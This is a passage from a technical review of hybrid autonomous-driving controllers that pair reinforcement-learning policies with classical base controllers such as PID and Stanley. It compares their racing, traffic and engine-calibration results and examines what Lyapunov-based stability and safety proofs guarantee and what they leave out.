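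If the controller has an integral term, the integral grows until it cancels a constant correction from the policy, as it would a steady crosswind. This protects the car from bad corrections but also removes good ones. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, warn that a base controller at full strength may counteract the network as if it were a disturbance. Their method assumes a base controller with no internal state, which rules out an integral term and therefore a full PID loop.

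### Less variation between training runs, at a price

Cheng and colleagues wanted to reduce the variation between training runs, which can be large enough that some seeds succeed and others fail. They show that mixing shrinks the variance of the command that comes from training:

$$\mathrm{Var}(u) = \left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(u_\theta)$$

At $\lambda = 4$ the variance falls to 1/25 and the standard deviation to 1/5. If the steering commands of networks from different runs had a standard deviation of 0.10 in the same situation, the mixed commands would have a standard deviation of 0.02.

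The variance falls because the base controller is the same in every run, and a base controller that drove badly would reduce it just as much. The theorem's comparison covers a single training update with the same gradient and learning rate. Cheng and colleagues point out that it applies to the variance of the policy, not of the reward. The reward can still vary a lot between runs, because a small difference in steering can decide whether a car clips a barrier.

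The drawback is a bias toward the base controller. Suppose the best steering command in a bend is 0.5 and the base controller gives 0.1. Even if the network outputs exactly 0.5, the mixed command at $\lambda = 4$ is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, which keeps 80% of the base controller's error. The network would have to output 2.1 to bring the mixed command to 0.5, but full lock is 1, so the mixed command can reach only 0.28.

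The paper's bound is the same 80%, or $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ in general, after training has converged. Cheng and colleagues state it as a distance between probability distributions, and they prove it by treating an average of two commands as a random choice between them. That step isn't valid in general, but the 80% figure is correct for the commands themselves if the network learns the best command.

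### Car-following and racing tests of CORE-RL

The first driving test used recordings of cars following each other along eight miles of single-lane public road. Cheng and colleagues divided the data into five-car chains and ten-second episodes, and the algorithm chose the fourth car's acceleration. The reward penalised fuel use and small gaps. The base controller was "bang-bang", meaning that it either accelerated at one fixed rate or braked at twice that rate to stay between the cars in front and behind.

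The mixed controller was trained with six seeds at each of several weights on the base controller. A weight of about 5 worked best, and the mixed controller earned more reward than either the base controller or reinforcement learning alone. With a low weight, the network had too much to learn from too little data, and with a high weight, it had little room to improve on the base controller. The other cars' movements came from recordings, so the car behind couldn't react to the controlled car.

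This test also shows that a command can be consistent across training runs without being smooth. At a weight of 5, the mixed command would vary less between training runs, but it would still contain 83% of every jump between acceleration and braking in the base command, unless the network's output happened to counteract the jump.

The second test used TORCS, a racing simulator, with a PID-like controller for each of steering, acceleration and braking. Cheng and colleagues trained with five seeds per weight on a single track. Here the best results came from changing $\lambda$ during the drive:

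$$\lambda = \lambda_{max}\left(1 - e^{-C|\delta|}\right)$$

$\delta$ is the error in the network's latest prediction of future reward, and $C$ sets how strongly the weight responds to that error. A network that predicts well gets more control. This version lapped faster than both the base controller and reinforcement learning alone. It also varied much less between runs than reinforcement learning alone.

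The racing result covers one track and one learning algorithm, DDPG. Cheng and colleagues also tried PPO and a related algorithm, but neither completed a lap during training without a base controller, so they left both out of the racing results. Their experiments include all of the four arms described earlier except the policy with a smoothing filter, and they didn't measure smoothness.

### Giving the network control only where it is confident

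Cramer and colleagues identify a fault in how CORE-RL learns. The method records the combined command and trains the network as though the network had issued it. They demonstrate the fault on a cart that must balance a pole, with a base controller that always pushes left. In the recorded data, zero total force keeps an upright pole balanced, so the network learns to output zero. Nothing then opposes the base controller's push, and the pole falls. A network trained on its own output learns to push back. When the relative weight of the two commands changes during training, only a network that also receives the current weight as an input succeeds.

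Their method, CHEQ, uses both fixes. It gives the network a share $w$ of the command and the base controller the rest:

$$u = (1-w)\,u_B + w\,u_\theta$$

Five other networks, called critics, each predict the total future reward. Their predictions tend to be similar in situations that training has covered well and to differ elsewhere, so CHEQ sets $w$ from their standard deviation. When the standard deviation is below 0.03, the network gets full control. Above 0.15, its share is 0.2, the same as in CORE-RL at a weight of 4. Between these limits the share changes linearly, so a standard deviation of 0.09 gives a share of 0.6.

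Cramer and colleagues tested CHEQ on a simulated racing car, with the Stanley rule for steering and a proportional speed controller as the base. They trained two versions on one track, using ten random seeds. One version updated the networks once per driving step and the other updated them 20 times. The 20-update version left the track fewer than 20 times on average during 1.5 million training steps. A fixed half-and-half mix of controller and learned policy left the track less often than the one-update version but was much slower.

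Cramer and colleagues then ran the ten trained networks on ten unseen tracks. The first version completed 97% of the runs, the second 95%, and the base controller alone 100%, though an appendix counts two failures for the second version instead of five. Both versions were notably faster than the base controller. Standard reinforcement learning and CORE-RL failed often, but the chosen CORE-RL setting left the network almost fully in control, so the comparison didn't test CORE-RL with a strong contribution from the base controller. The base controller has no training seeds to vary, so its perfect record comes from only ten tracks, and its true failure rate on similar tracks could still be as high as 26%.

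In the runs that failed, the critics disagreed as intended and control passed to the base controller, but it couldn't prevent the failure. The base controller's target speed never exceeds 8 m/s. By itself it wouldn't enter a tight bend as fast as the network does, so its safety record is little evidence of how well it can take over in a bend at that speed. Designers of a hybrid can't assume that the base controller is safe in situations that only the network gets into.

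### Phasing out the base controller

CHEQ still needs its base controller on the car. Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, remove it gradually during training. Their combined command, before random exploration, is

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_B + f$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of training. The base controller supplies its full command at the start, half of it after an eighth of training, and nothing after a quarter.

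Each increase in $\alpha$ removes part of the command, which the network has to replace. The algorithm collects driving data with the old $\alpha$, then raises $\alpha$ before updating the network, so the update trains the network to supply the missing part. PPO tolerates the small mismatch between the policy that collected the data and the one it is updating. Training was less stable when the researchers raised $\alpha$ before collecting the data.

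The simulated cars were one-tenth of full size and trained on 15 computer-generated tracks for 2.5 million steps, which took under 15 minutes per run. The base controller was the Stanley rule, which follows a precomputed racing line and requires the car's exact position. The network used laser distance measurements, the car's speed and turning rate, and its previous commands.

The researchers also trained a standard hybrid, which keeps the Stanley controller permanently, and a network with no base controller. They trained each method with five seeds. Every network drove five laps from each of ten starting positions on six unseen tracks. Five of the tracks were generated, and the sixth was a map of the researchers' real track in Munich. After a crash, the car went back to the centre line with a five-second penalty.

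| | Time for five laps (s), all six tracks | Collisions per lap, all six | Istanbul | Munich | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley controller alone | 53.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 51.78 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Standard hybrid | 58.03 | 0.22 | 1.24 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Base controller phased out | 47.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(The generated tracks have city names but don't copy real circuits.)

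The standard hybrid averaged the most collisions per lap, but nearly all of them happened on one track. Each track had 250 laps (five networks, ten starts and five laps), so the hybrid crashed about 310 times on Istanbul and about 22 times on the other five tracks combined. Without Istanbul, the hybrid averages about 0.02 collisions per lap, compared with 0.08 for reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning alone crashed only on Munich, so without that track it averages zero and the hybrid averages 0.26. Because either ranking depends on a single track, these six tracks can't show which of the two is safer.

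Lap times have the same problem. Without Istanbul, the standard hybrid takes 52.3 s a lap and reinforcement learning alone takes 52.5 s. The published figures are also averages over seeds, so they don't show whether one network crashed six times a lap on Istanbul or all five crashed about once a lap. The first would suggest a failed training run, and the second a fault in the design.

The phased-out controller was the fastest of the four on all six tracks. It had no recorded collisions, although rounding could hide one crash per track.

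The base controller reduced crashes during training. The standard hybrid and the phased-out version each crashed fewer than 1,500 times in total, far less often than reinforcement learning alone. With a slower base controller that steers toward the largest gap ahead, the phased-out version crashed fewer than 500 times. After training, the standard hybrid crashed 0.01 times per lap on the 15 training tracks, compared with 0.04 for reinforcement learning alone.

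### Why a permanent base controller might hurt

On the Istanbul track, neither the Stanley controller alone nor the networks trained without it had any recorded collisions. The track therefore wasn't too hard for either approach, so the trouble probably came from combining them.

Trumpp and colleagues argue that a permanent base controller helps early in training but later forces the network to keep overriding it. One of their experiments supports this for speed. The more slowly they phased out the base controller, the closer the final performance came to that of the standard hybrid. They didn't report the same comparison for collisions.

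The collisions may occur because the network doesn't receive the command it is correcting. Its listed inputs don't include the Stanley controller's current command, which depends on a racing line that the laser scanner can't detect. On familiar tracks, the network can learn which commands usually go with which surroundings. Suppose the right steering in a certain kind of bend is 0.1 and the Stanley controller gives 0.3. The network learns to add −0.2. On a new track, the racing line through a similar-looking bend may be different, so that the Stanley controller gives only 0.05. The same correction then produces −0.15, which steers the car the wrong way.

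Nobody has tested this explanation on the Istanbul crashes, and it doesn't account for how well the hybrid drove on most of the other new tracks. A simple test would be to retrain the network with the base command as an input. *SwingRL* (2026), a method for controlling a load that hangs from a crane, already gives its network this input. The network receives the command that the base controller would execute, after all limits and smoothing, and adds a bounded correction.

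A tight cap would also reduce this kind of error, since a correction of at most 0.05 couldn't have reversed the steering in the example. But it would stop the network from correcting the base controller's large errors in bends. Trumpp and colleagues criticise earlier racing hybrids for using a small cap, which they say keeps early training stable but later prevents the network from reaching its full potential.

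### Tests on the small racing car

Trumpp and colleagues also ran some of the controllers on a real one-tenth-scale car on the Munich track. For the main comparison, no network had trained on that track, and each learned method used its best seed. The phased-out policy completed five laps in 30.5 s, reinforcement learning alone took 34.4 s, and the classical controller that steers toward gaps took 40.2 s. The phased-out policy reached 5 m/s and took 2 s longer than in simulation. It also steered smoothly around two obstacles placed on the track. After further simulated training on a map of the track, it finished in 28.1 s.

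The drive also exposed faults in the simulation. The motor stuttered for 1.5 s after the start, and the car had to brake hard in the first corner.

These runs show that a policy can learn from a classical controller in simulation and then drive a small real car without it. They don't show that a permanent base controller is harmful, because the researchers ran neither the standard hybrid nor the Stanley controller on the real car. The final policy still relies on a low-level controller in the car to act on the steering angle and target speed it outputs. Without the Stanley controller, however, the system doesn't need to know the car's position on a map. The network takes only 3.5 ms to process a scan and issue a command.

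Trumpp and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces a "non-verifiable neural policy" and gives up the explicit limits that a classical controller can provide. With a capped correction, an engineer can at least calculate how far the command may move from a known formula. Once the base controller is removed, there is no such formula, and the evidence for safety is the laps the car has completed.

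### Classical controllers used only as teachers

The same racing study tests two other ways to learn from the Stanley controller without keeping it. One network imitated half a million steps of recorded Stanley driving, then continued with reinforcement learning. It had almost no collisions on the training tracks but 0.06 per lap on the unseen ones, about the same as reinforcement learning alone. The other network was trained to reproduce the Stanley command as an extra task during reinforcement learning. Its collision rate on the unseen tracks rounded to zero, and only the phased-out version was faster than its time of 49.6 s.

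Cheng and colleagues also had poor results when they used the classical controller as a teacher only at the start of training. On a pole-balancing task, networks that imitated the controller before reinforcement learning varied a lot between runs and did worse than CORE-RL. A network may lose what it learned by imitation if nothing in later training preserves it. Continued teaching looks more promising, but the evidence comes from only two studies, one of which didn't involve driving.

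*Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration* uses the teacher throughout training in CARLA. At each step the car executes the teacher's steering command with a set probability and the network's command otherwise. The reward also includes a penalty of half the squared difference between the two commands, with a weight that changes during training.

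The teacher drove poorly outside the conditions it was tuned for, and couldn't complete a lap on a different track or at a changing speed. The trained network, steering without the teacher, drove around a circle of 50 m radius at every tested throttle setting. Its average sideways error was about 3 mm at 40% throttle and 10 cm at full throttle. It also drove an unfamiliar track shaped like the Monza circuit. In CORE-RL, a permanent base controller with the teacher's faults would have seriously impaired the driving, because the network contributes only a fifth of the command when the controller's weight is 4.

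The experiment doesn't establish how much the teacher contributed. The researchers compared the network's training loss with and without the teacher, but not how the finished policies drove, so a network trained without it might have driven just as well. They also describe a shift from imitation toward following the track, but in the recorded weights they describe, the reward for following the track dominated at first and imitation later.

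### Corrections in traffic and engine control

More recent work outside racing also finds that a single permanent base controller can hold the network back. *Multi-residual Mixture of Experts Learning for Cooperative Control in Multi-vehicle Systems* (Jayawardana, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained automated cars to reduce emissions at traffic lights, simulating nearly 5,000 traffic situations at 2,573 intersections in three US cities. One of its base controllers was GLOSA, a common method that uses the timing of the lights to suggest a speed that lets the car pass without stopping. GLOSA ignores surrounding traffic and works poorly in congestion.

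Their new method lets the network choose among five base controllers and add a correction to the chosen one. One of the five always commands zero acceleration, so choosing it leaves the whole command to the network. The table gives the reduction in emissions, compared with simulated human driving, when every car is automated:

| | Dallas–Fort Worth | Atlanta | Salt Lake City |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOSA alone | 1.31% | 3.71% | 1.49% |
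| Learned correction added to GLOSA | 1.26% | 2.58% | 1.50% |
| Network with no base controller | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.33% |
| Correction added to a chosen base controller | 9.98% | 14.40% | 10.32% |

Adding a correction to GLOSA gave no real benefit in two cities and made emissions worse in Atlanta. In principle, the network could have matched the better methods, because a large enough correction can cancel any base command. Its failure to do so suggests that a badly suited base controller makes learning harder, even when it doesn't prevent a good solution.

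Most networks with no base controller also failed, so removing it does not reliably solve the problem. In the successful method, the network relied mainly on constant gentle acceleration early in training, apparently to learn how to move off. Later it used gentle deceleration and the zero command more. The base controller in the racing study was similarly most useful at the beginning, but the traffic study measured emissions and traffic flow, not collisions or smoothness.

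In engine control, Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026), in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to keep what the network learned without keeping the network. They worked on a table in a diesel engine's control unit that sets how much air should enter the engine, given its speed and the amount of fuel injected. The control unit was real and the engine simulated. Their procedure has four steps:

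1. The network adds small, capped corrections to the table's values while the simulated car drives.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the corrections, with penalties for two pollutants (nitrogen oxides and soot) and for errors in boost pressure.
3. The researchers read off the best network's correction at each grid point of the table and add it to the stored value.
4. Training starts again from the new table.

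After five rounds and 295 hours of simulated driving, the tuned table performed about as well as the manufacturer's own. It produced less nitrogen oxide and slightly more soot. The best network scored −570.6 on the combined reward, against −574.9 for the manufacturer's table, a difference of less than 1%.

This procedure caps the change in each round but not the total change. By the fourth round, some values had fallen to 60% of their starting values. Small corrections can therefore add up to a controller very different from the original, but an engineer can inspect the whole table between rounds and reject a change before it reaches a vehicle.

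A steering correction could go into a table in the same way if it depended only on speed and road curvature, but not if it depended on hundreds of laser measurements. For a PID controller, Kampmeier and colleagues propose searching for new gains that reproduce the corrected behaviour as closely as possible, though this would lose some of what the network had learned. They haven't demonstrated this on a PID loop, but the result would be an ordinary PID controller with fixed gains, which engineers can analyse with standard stability theory.

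## What stability proofs cover and what they leave out

A stability proof shows that a car's error will shrink to zero, or at least stay within a stated limit, if certain assumptions hold. Engineers have such proofs for feedback loops with fixed gains. A learned policy breaks some of these assumptions because nobody can write a short formula for its output. Most proofs for hybrid controllers therefore treat the network's output as a disturbance of limited size and show that the classical controller can correct for it.

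### Stability, Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

The car in the first section, with a proportional gain of 0.5 and no integral term, settled at 8.33 m/s. If $x$ is the difference between its speed and that value, the equations reduce to $dx/dt = -0.6x$. A system is stable if it stays near its resting point after starting near it, and asymptotically stable if it also returns there. This car is both, since the size of $x$ always shrinks toward zero.

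A Lyapunov function can prove this without anyone solving the equation. It is a quantity $V$ that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing until the system gets there. Here $V = x^2$ works, because

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2x\,(-0.6x) = -1.2x^2$$

Suppose a network adds a correction $w$ of at most 0.3 m/s² in either direction. Then $dV/dt$ is at most $-1.2x^2 + 0.6|x|$, which is negative whenever $|x|$ is above 0.5. A car within 0.5 m/s of its resting speed therefore stays within that range, however the correction varies. A set of states that the system can't leave once inside is called an invariant set.

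The proof doesn't guarantee smooth commands. The correction could flip between +0.3 and −0.3 m/s² twenty times a second without taking the car out of the set.

### A fast tracking loop under a slower policy

When a policy sets the target, the usual argument has two steps. The engineer first assumes that the car always matches its target and checks that the policy's choices produce sensible driving, then shows that the tracking loop is fast enough for that assumption to be nearly true. According to *A review of path following control strategies for autonomous robotic vehicles* (2022), a bounded tracking error then gives a bounded path error, but it is generally not trivial to prove that performance is maintained when tracking is imperfect.

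A car-following example shows how much faster the tracking loop has to be. The car in front drives at a constant speed, and $x$ is the distance by which the gap exceeds its desired value. The policy sets the target speed to the front car's speed plus $kx$. The tracking loop closes speed errors with a time constant $\tau$, which means that about 63% of an error is gone after $\tau$ seconds. Together they give

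$$\tau\,\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + \frac{dx}{dt} + kx = 0$$

The overshoot depends only on how $1/k$, the policy's response time, compares with $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 0.5 s:

| Policy's response time | Ratio to $\tau$ | Overshoot | Delay at which the car becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4 | none | 2.7 s |
| 1.5 s | 3 | 0.4% | 2.0 s |
| 0.5 s | 1 | 16% | 0.58 s |

This matches the common rule of thumb that the inner loop should be "at least 3 times as fast" as the outer loop, which APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* gives as the correct answer.

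The last column applies when the policy acts on an outdated measurement of the gap. UniAD-Base takes 0.56 s to produce a plan. If it starts each plan when the previous one is finished, the car acts on information that is between 0.56 s and 1.12 s old. An average delay of 0.84 s would make the fastest policy in the table unstable but leave the other two stable.

The outer loop's speed depends on how fast the network moves the target, not how often the network runs. A network running at 20 Hz can still be a slow outer loop if its targets change gradually. Control Global's *Cascade Control Perspective Tips* says that a burst of oscillation can occur when the outer loop moves the target faster than the inner loop can respond. It suggests replacing the two loops with a single loop if the inner loop is too slow and has no other advantage. Direct control at 20 Hz is a single loop of this kind.

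General stability theorems for a slow system running on top of a fast one don't fit a driving policy well. *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization* (2019) derives sufficient conditions for stability when the slow part is an optimiser such as gradient descent, whose equations are known. Trimpe and D'Andrea's *A Limiting Property of the Matrix Exponential with Application to Multi-loop Control* assumes a linear system and high gains in the inner loop.

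High gains lead to saturation. A loop with a time constant of 0.5 s should remove 95% of a speed error in 1.5 s. For a 10 m/s jump in target speed, this requires an initial acceleration of 20 m/s². A car limited to 3 m/s² needs at least 3.3 s to reach the target, so the loop is much slower than in the proof.

Tyres impose a similar limit on steering. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) gives the highest steady turning rate as $\mu g/v$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $g$ is gravity and $v$ is speed. At 80 km/h on packed snow, where $\mu$ is roughly 0.3, this is 7.6° per second. At that speed, the saloon that Yahagi and colleagues simulated turns at 7.4° per second for each degree of steering, so one degree uses nearly all the grip. Once the tyres reach their limit, more steering doesn't turn the car faster, and a proof based on a linear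 model no longer applies.

A network that keeps learning on the vehicle needs another separation of speeds, because each update changes the controller. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) requires the weights to change slowly compared with the vehicle's motion. It also requires a permanent baseline controller strong enough to make the vehicle settle quickly for any fixed set of weights.

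### CORE-RL's stability theorem

CORE-RL, the method that averages a network's command with a base controller's, comes with a theorem about how far the system can stray. Cheng and colleagues describe the vehicle with a linear model and put everything the model omits into an error term. They then prove that the state $s$, measured as deviations from the target, converges to a region of radius

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(2\,\|P\|\,C_D + \frac{2}{1+\lambda}\,\|PB\|\,C_\pi\right)$$

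The terms have the following meanings:

- $\sigma$ is the robustness of the base controller, or how strongly it reduces the Lyapunov function $V = s^T P s$.
- $C_D$ is the largest possible model error.
- $C_\pi$ is the largest possible difference between the network's command and the base controller's.
- $\|P\|$ and $\|PB\|$ measure how strongly model errors and commands can raise $V$.
- $\lambda$ is the weight on the base controller.

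The proof works like the speed example. The base controller lowers $V$ at a rate that grows with the square of the distance from the target, while the model error and the network can raise it only at a rate proportional to the distance. $V$ therefore falls whenever the distance is large enough.

With a robustness of 2, a model error of 0.1, a correction bound of 1 and both norms equal to 1, the radius is

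$$\rho = \frac{1}{2}\left(0.2 + \frac{2}{1+\lambda}\right) = 0.1 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

It is 1.1 at a weight of 0 and 0.3 at a weight of 4. It approaches 0.1, the effect of model error alone, as the weight grows. Raising the weight from 0 to 4 therefore reduces it by 0.8, and raising the weight further can reduce it by at most another 0.2.

The region is somewhat larger than the theorem states. The proof shows that $V$ falls everywhere outside a ball of radius $\rho$, but inside the ball $V$ may rise, and the car may leave the ball in a direction that has little weight in $V$. The car can't leave a surrounding ellipse, along whose edge $V$ is constant. If $V$ weights one direction four times as heavily as another, that ellipse reaches twice as far as the ball, so a radius of 0.3 permits deviations of up to 0.6. The theorem gives a guarantee only if the whole ellipse lies in the region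 where the base controller works.

The guarantee is also weaker for the racing version, whose weight $\lambda$ varies. Because $\lambda$ can fall close to zero, the theorem guarantees only the radius at the lowest weight, which is 1.1 in the example.

The larger problem is that the theorem doesn't cover the paper's driving tests. It assumes an H-infinity base controller, a linear rule designed to minimise the worst-case effect of disturbances. Cheng and colleagues used one only to balance a pole on a simulated cart, where the largest deviation did shrink as the weight increased. Their car-following test used a bang-bang controller, and their racing test used PID-like ones. An engineer could derive a similar bound for a PID loop by treating the integral as an extra state, but Cheng and colleagues don't do this. Bang-bang control is further from the theorem's assumptions because its command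 jumps instead of growing with the error.

The base controller can itself be learned. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) uses a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning as the stabilising controller and adds a limited correction to it. The limit keeps the combined command close to the policy's own, but the combined controller is only as stable as that policy.

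### How far a car drifts from its commanded path

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, prove a different kind of bound for a policy that they trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA and then moved to a real van. The policy outputs a speed and a path curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. A PID loop tracks the speed, and a geometric formula converts the curvature to a steering angle. If the vehicle's actual curvature is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, then after a time $T$ the sideways error is at most

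$$|\Delta y| \le \frac{v^2 T^2}{2}\,\epsilon$$

A curvature error of $\epsilon$ turns the car away from its intended heading at a rate of up to $v\epsilon$, so the heading error after $t$ seconds is at most $v\epsilon t$. The car's sideways speed is at most $v$ times the heading error, or $v^2\epsilon t$, and integrating this from 0 to $T$ gives the bound of $\frac{1}{2}v^2\epsilon T^2$ on the sideways error.

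In CARLA's default car, which has a wheelbase of 2.875 m, a curvature error of 0.01 per metre corresponds to about 1.6° of steering. Over one second, the bound on drift from this error is 0.09 m at 4.2 m/s, the van's speed limit in its first tests, and 4.5 m at 30 m/s, which is more than the width of a lane. At 30 m/s, the same error would also cause 9 m/s² of unwanted sideways acceleration, close to the limit of grip on a dry road. An error a tenth as large is more realistic at that speed and still allows a drift of 0.45 m.

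The paper calls $T$ a number of steps, but the bound comes out in metres only if $T$ is in seconds. Speed squared times seconds squared gives metres squared, and multiplying by curvature, which is per metre, gives metres. At 20 Hz, using $T = 20$ instead of $T = 1$ for one second would make the bound 400 times too large, or 35 m at 4.2 m/s.

The bound keeps growing with time, reaching 8.8 m after ten seconds at 4.2 m/s, so this is not a stability result. Huang and colleagues argue that running the loop at 20 Hz shortens the time over which errors build up. That is true only if the policy detects the drift and steers back, which the proof doesn't establish.

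They also combine the tracking bound with two others into a guarantee about the total reward on the real vehicle. One of its terms is $2Rd/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $d$ measures from 0 to 1 how much the real inputs differ from those in training. At the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.98, this term is $5{,}000Rd$. The total reward always lies between $-50R$ and $50R$, so the guarantee rules nothing out once $d$ reaches 0.02. At that value, even the best possible classifier could tell real inputs from simulated ones with only 51% accuracy, and real camera data is unlikely to match a simulator that closely.

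### Two stable controllers can be unstable together

Many hybrid controllers change their gains or switch between components while the car is moving. Proving that each setting is stable doesn't prove that the whole controller is stable, because the timing of the changes can add energy to the car's motion.

A standard example has a spring-like controller with two gains. Let $y$ be the car's sideways offset at constant speed, and suppose that steering produces the sideways acceleration

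$$\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} = -k\,y - 0.2\,\frac{dy}{dt}$$

The controllers with $k$ fixed at 4 and at 1 are both stable. With $k$ at 4, a car that starts 1 m to the left swings 0.85 m to the right, then a smaller distance back to the left, and eventually settles. With $k$ at 1, the first swing to the right is 0.73 m.

Now suppose a policy uses $k = 4$ while the car is returning to its path and $k = 1$ while it is moving away. The strong gain pulls the car across the path at 1.84 m/s, more than twice the speed the weak gain alone would have produced. The weak gain then takes over and is slow to stop the car, which swings 1.59 m to the right, then 2.53 m to the left, then 4.02 m to the right within seven seconds.

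A policy might learn a pattern like this, since correcting strongly when returning and gently otherwise could look reasonable over a short period. Training would discourage it only if episodes were long enough for the growing swings to reduce the reward.

The usual remedy is to find one Lyapunov function that falls under every setting the policy can choose. Then the order and timing of the changes don't matter, because $V$ falls before and after each one. In the example such a function exists if the damping is higher. Raising it from 0.2 to 2 allows

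$$V = 4y^2 + 2y\dot y + \dot y^2$$

where $\dot y$ is the sideways speed. With $k = 4$, $V$ changes at a rate of $-2V$. With $k = 1$, the rate is $-2(y^2 - y\dot y + \dot y^2)$, which is also negative except at rest on the path. The rate for any gain between 1 and 4 lies between these two, so the policy can choose freely within that range. CORE-RL already has this property, since its $V$ comes from the base controller and doesn't depend on the weight.

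Finding a common function is harder for a real vehicle with many settings. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) trains one alongside a policy that sets the gains of a two-joint robot arm, and requires the function to decrease at every control step. A learned function is a weaker basis for a proof than one derived from equations, because it may be wrong in states that were rare in training. Training the policy was also unreliable in the hardest case, where friction depended on the arm's motion over a long period: four of ten runs either diverged or produced a policy that ignored the arm's load.

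Another remedy is to change the gains less often, as Lakhani and colleagues did. In the example, if the policy kept each gain for several swings, damping would remove more energy than switching added.

### Guarantees that include the learned policy

Safety usually means staying within particular limits, such as the edges of a lane, which is different from deviating only slightly from a target. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023) prove a result about such limits in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add a network's output to a linear base controller and compute an ellipse, $V = s^T P s \le 1$, that fits inside all the limits, so the system is safe if it never leaves the ellipse.

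Their method puts the safety condition into the reward. At each step, the linear model predicts the next value of $V$ under the base controller alone, $\hat V_{k+1}$. The safety part of the reward is the difference between that prediction and the actual value:

$$r_k = \hat V_{k+1} - V_{k+1}$$

The design of the base controller ensures that $\hat V_{k+1}$ is at most $\alpha V_k$, for a chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $r_k$ is never below $\alpha - 1$, then

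$$V_{k+1} = \hat V_{k+1} - r_k \le \alpha V_k + (1-\alpha) \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $V$ now at 0.9, the model predicts that $V$ will be at most 0.72. The actual value may be up to 0.2 higher, so it is at most 0.92 and the system stays inside.

This is stronger than the CORE-RL theorem. It guarantees limits that the engineer chose in advance, and it needs no cap on the network's output because the actual value of $V$ already includes the effects of the network and of model error. But the condition on $r_k$ must hold in every state inside the ellipse, including untested states. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that checking it would require testing the whole region, and that a policy that satisfies it may not exist if the linear model is too inaccurate.

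The tests used a simulated cart and pole and a simulated four-legged robot, not a car. The robot stayed within its limits in all four combinations of speed and slippery ground, but it left the smaller ellipse in the two with harder speed commands. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning for ten times as many steps broke the limits in all four.

The guarantee did not hold on a real robot. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reports that a policy trained this way in a simulator failed to keep a four-legged robot within its limits. Training had included random delays and friction, but the real robot still differed from the simulated one.

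The new method no longer requires the network to be safe. The network learns on the robot itself, inside a region smaller than the safe one. When the robot reaches the edge of that region, a physics-based controller takes over, using a linear model updated for the current state. According to the theorem, this controller keeps the robot within its limits and returns it to the smaller region, where the network resumes control. Because each intervention ends in a region known to be safe, the proof doesn't need a single Lyapunov function for both controllers.

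The space between the two regions allows for delay. If a car drifts sideways at 1 m/s and the takeover needs 0.2 s to have any effect, the car uses up 0.2 m of that space before the controller can start correcting.

On the real robot, the network learned to stay within the limits without help after 20 episodes of 15 seconds each. With the physics-based controller on standby, the robot also stayed within them through kicks, pushes and sudden loads. On a simulated course over rough and icy ground, the complete system finished in 45.3 s and the physics-based controller alone in 55.5 s. With each of four other safety methods, the robot fell or collided. The paper lists only one outcome for each method, so the comparison shows little about failure rates.

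The theorem still assumes a limit on how wrong the physical model can be. Mao and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee this limit in conditions such as a snow squall, and they add a mechanism that estimates the model error during operation and compensates for it. The uncertainty is now in the physical model rather than the network, where it is easier to measure but can still change suddenly on a road.

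### Wrong targets, missed pedestrians and other drivers

All these proofs take the target as given and define error relative to it, so $V$ falls to zero even when following the target takes the car through a red light.

A policy's choices can change the collision rate even when the tracking bound stays the same. In simulation, Huang and colleagues trained three policies that differed only in their reward, all with the same PID speed loop and steering formula. Near the end of training, the policies' collision rates were 0.65, 0.40 and 0.31. The policies had trained in only one CARLA town, and their performance collapsed in other towns even though the tracking loop hadn't changed.

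The same experiment gives evidence against the hybrid. Under direct control, policies trained with the three kinds of reward had 11.3, 8.9 and 9.7 collisions per kilometre. With the PID loop and steering formula, they had 16.3, 20.6 and 13.7. This is close to the comparison described as missing in the section on waypoints, since the rewards were the same and the amount of training was nearly the same. The researchers suggest that the new interface couldn't reproduce the fine manoeuvres available under direct control. But they trained each PID version only once and each direct-control version three times, and the figures come from training, when the policy was still trying out actions. The results show that a bound on tracking error is no evidence of fewer collisions, but they don't show that PID tracking generally causes collisions.

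The proofs also don't cover a pedestrian whom the camera fails to detect, because the state $s$ contains quantities such as offset, heading and speed, which the pedestrian doesn't change. Some methods add obstacles through a barrier function, which is positive in safe states and which the controller must keep from falling below zero. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists work that applies barrier functions to vehicle tracking and collision avoidance. The barrier depends on the obstacle's measured position, so it offers no protection from an obstacle that the car hasn't detected. If the obstacle moves, the proof also needs a limit on its motion.

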